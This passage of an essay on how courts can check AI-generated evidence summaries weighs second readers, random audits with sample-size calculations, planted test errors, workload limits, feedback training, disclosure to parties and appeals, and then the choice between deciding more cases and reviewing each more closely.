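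Reading every Los Angeles request twice would take another 2,000 hours a year at the current pace, while reading only the most serious tenth twice would take another 200. Before running the tool, a court would have to decide which cases count as serious, because a summary that omits the serious point would make the case look routine.

A court that wants to catch errors should send a second reader some of the outputs that reviewers accepted, as well as those they changed. Prisons in Catalonia use a tool called RisCanvi to estimate whether prisoners will reoffend. An official who changes its estimate needs another person to validate the change, according to Agudo and colleagues. They also cite a report that officials disagreed with the tool only 3.2% of the time. The validation rule may not be the cause of this low rate, but it makes disagreeing slower than agreeing.

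When two people review the same draft under pressure, each can rely on the other. The second may skim it because a trusted colleague has approved it, and the first may skim it because someone else will read it later.

### Rechecking a random sample

To learn how many errors get through, a court can pick approved files at random and have someone review them again in full, without the tool's output. At the 14.1 minutes per file that the Los Angeles research assistants needed, 200 files would take 47 hours.

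Suppose 5% of approved files contain an uncaught error. A sample of 200 approved files would include about ten of these. If the auditor finds all ten, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate runs from roughly 2.5% to 9%. The court would know that errors are getting through, but not whether they affect one file in 40 or one in 11.

Detecting a change takes many more files. Suppose the court shortens its checks and the error rate rises from 5% to 8%. The usual formula for the number of files needed in each period is:

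n = [1.96 √(2p(1 − p)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Here p₁ is 5%, p₂ is 8% and p is their average, 6.5%. The two constants are set for an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. The court would need about 1,060 files from before the change and 1,060 from after it, or about 500 hours of work. With only 200 files from each period, it would have less than a one in four chance of detecting the rise. If the court only wanted to test whether the rate had risen above a fixed standard of 5%, a single sample of about 480 files would be enough.

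Auditors make mistakes too. If an auditor wrongly objected to 5% of the 190 correct files in the first example, those nine or ten false objections would nearly double the apparent error rate. Using three readers per file, as in the Los Angeles audit, would reduce these mistakes but triple the cost.

Audits work best for checking facts, such as dates, amounts and quotations. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that the only way to assess the outcome of a legal procedure is another legal procedure, so an auditor can't simply mark a judge's decision as wrong. Judges also needn't do the audits themselves. Banks (2026) concludes in *Judges-in-the-loop?* that overseeing high-risk tools is too big a task for the judges who use them to handle alone.

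Audits do not add to the number of cases a court completes, so a court under pressure can cancel them without any immediate effect on its figures. Rechecking 20 files each week would take less than five hours and produce a sample of 1,040 files in a year.

### Planting known errors

A court can measure how often its reviewers catch errors by planting some in their ordinary work, for example by deleting a payment from an AI summary while leaving the evidence unchanged. If reviewers find 30 of 50 planted errors, the catch rate is 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 46% to 72%. An audit can't give this rate because it finds the errors that reviewers missed but not those they caught.

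Together, the two methods let a court estimate how often the tool makes errors. If reviewers catch 60% of errors and 5% of approved files still contain one, the tool must be making errors in about 12.5% of files. If later audits find errors in a larger share of approved files, the court can tell whether the tool is making more mistakes or the reviewers are catching fewer.

Preparing 50 realistic errors to plant, at 15 minutes each, would take 12 or 13 hours. The court would also need a reliable way to remove them, because a planted error that reached a signed judgment would harm someone. Testing on closed cases avoids this danger but is less realistic.

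Planting errors in an AI tool's output gives a reliable estimate of how many errors reviewers catch only if the planted errors resemble the real ones. If the planted errors are misspelt names and the real ones are missing payments, the estimated catch rate will be too high. Reviewers who expect planted errors may also search harder, which is good for litigants but makes the result a poor estimate of the catch rate in a court that doesn't plant any. If managers use the scores to rank staff, reviewers may start to flag everything, so the court also has to count false alarms.

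### Limits on files per day

An attorney who spends 14.1 minutes on each file can review about 30 in a seven-hour day, compared with 105 at the four-minute pace in Los Angeles. A daily limit of 30 would give attorneys time for thorough checks, but the court would have to hire more people to keep up. With its present attorney hours, it could review about 8,500 of its 30,000 annual requests this way, leaving the other 21,500 in a queue.

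No experiment has tested a daily limit on court reviewers' workload. There is indirect evidence for one, since deadlines made people rely more on AI in some studies, and Israeli judges put more work into each case after their caseloads fell. Laux and Ruschemeier also list workload among the causes of automation bias that the organisation using the tool controls.

A daily limit on files fails if the court tracks only the number reviewed. A reviewer can finish 30 files in two hours and spend the rest of the day on other work. A manager can also suspend the limit whenever the queue grows. Time stamps can reveal some of this. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention. An approval 40 seconds after someone opened a long file would be hard to explain. A long interval is weaker evidence of care than a short one is of inattention, because the reviewer may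 have left the file open during lunch.

### Training on missed errors

A court could use the results of its audits and planted errors to show reviewers what they missed. Spending an hour a month on this would take less than 1% of a 1,600-hour working year.

Ordinary feedback could make review less reliable. Kokje and colleagues describe an earlier face-matching experiment in which participants learned after each decision whether they had been right. The more often they saw that the AI's advice was correct, the more they relied on it. A good tool is right most of the time, so a clerk who hears about every result may learn mainly to trust it. The training would need to focus on the tool's errors and how someone could have found them.

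Even that may not be easy. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* describes experiments in which physicians struggled to learn from evidence that contradicted an AI system's suggestions. An attorney who has learned to look for old payments still needs time to open the account statements.

### Telling the parties

If a court discloses its use of AI, the parties can help check the output, and the court doesn't have to pay them. A one-sentence notice could tell them that AI summarised the evidence, but giving them the summary itself, with page references, would be much more useful because they could compare it with what they know. Some judges would object that this exposes their private preparation, and dealing with the parties' corrections would take time.

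The parties in the UK tax case were well placed to check the AI's output, but in a default case there is usually nobody to do so. A notice about AI is unlikely to reach a defendant who never received the claim, and a defendant who appears without a lawyer may not know which missing fact matters.

Disclosure could even make the remaining errors favor one side. A debt buyer's lawyers have strong reason to report a summary that understates the debt, but much less reason to report one that omits an early final payment. If only one side can check the summaries, the court will tend to correct the mistakes that hurt that side.

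### What an appeal can correct

An appeal can remove an invented case, correct a misstated rule or overturn a decision that the evidence doesn't support. It also produces a public explanation that other judges can learn from. But appeal judges usually work from the trial record and defer to the trial judge's findings of fact. They may never learn that a summary left out a message from the homeowner, especially if nobody mentioned it at trial.

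The correction also comes late. The reversal in the Fresno case came 17 months after the tentative ruling. A person who lost by default can usually ask the same court to set the judgment aside, but may not learn of the judgment until an employer starts deducting money from their wages.

### More cases or closer review

If a tool saves time, a court can decide more cases or check each one more carefully. The argument for deciding more cases is that waiting also does harm. If 10,000 cases are waiting and a court completes 4,000 a year in order of arrival, a new claimant waits 30 months. If the court completes 35% more cases, as a 26% time saving would allow, the wait falls to about 22 months. The eight-month difference could affect whether a builder's business survives, whether a witness still remembers the events, or how long an accused person spends in custody before trial. Using the saved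 time to catch a few more errors would certainly make thousands of people wait longer for judgment.

Supporters of closer review reply that a faster judgment does not help the person it wrongs. Worledge and colleagues argue that spare capacity would give courts time they now lack to reconsider how much they do to ensure accurate outcomes. Dominguez Braswell wants judges to demand tools that make them "better, not just faster". She also warns that useful pauses "add friction that metrics punish". Court statistics count completed cases but not missed errors, so courts are likely to spend the saved time on more cases unless someone decides otherwise.

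The right choice between faster decisions and closer review depends on who is waiting and who would suffer from errors. In a criminal court, defendants and victims both wait, so faster decisions can help the same people whom careful review protects. The case for closer review is much stronger in the Los Angeles debt cases, where a company is waiting for judgment and an uncaught error usually harms an absent defendant. The 500 or so hours that the Default Assistant might save in a year would be enough time for both audit samples of 1,060 files.

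A court could take on more cases only while its audited error rate stays below a limit. But if a court that rechecks 20 files a week needs a year to detect a rise in the error rate from 5% to 8%, and it handles 30,000 files in that year, it would approve about 900 extra flawed ones. Raising the number of cases in small steps and auditing more heavily after each increase would be safer.
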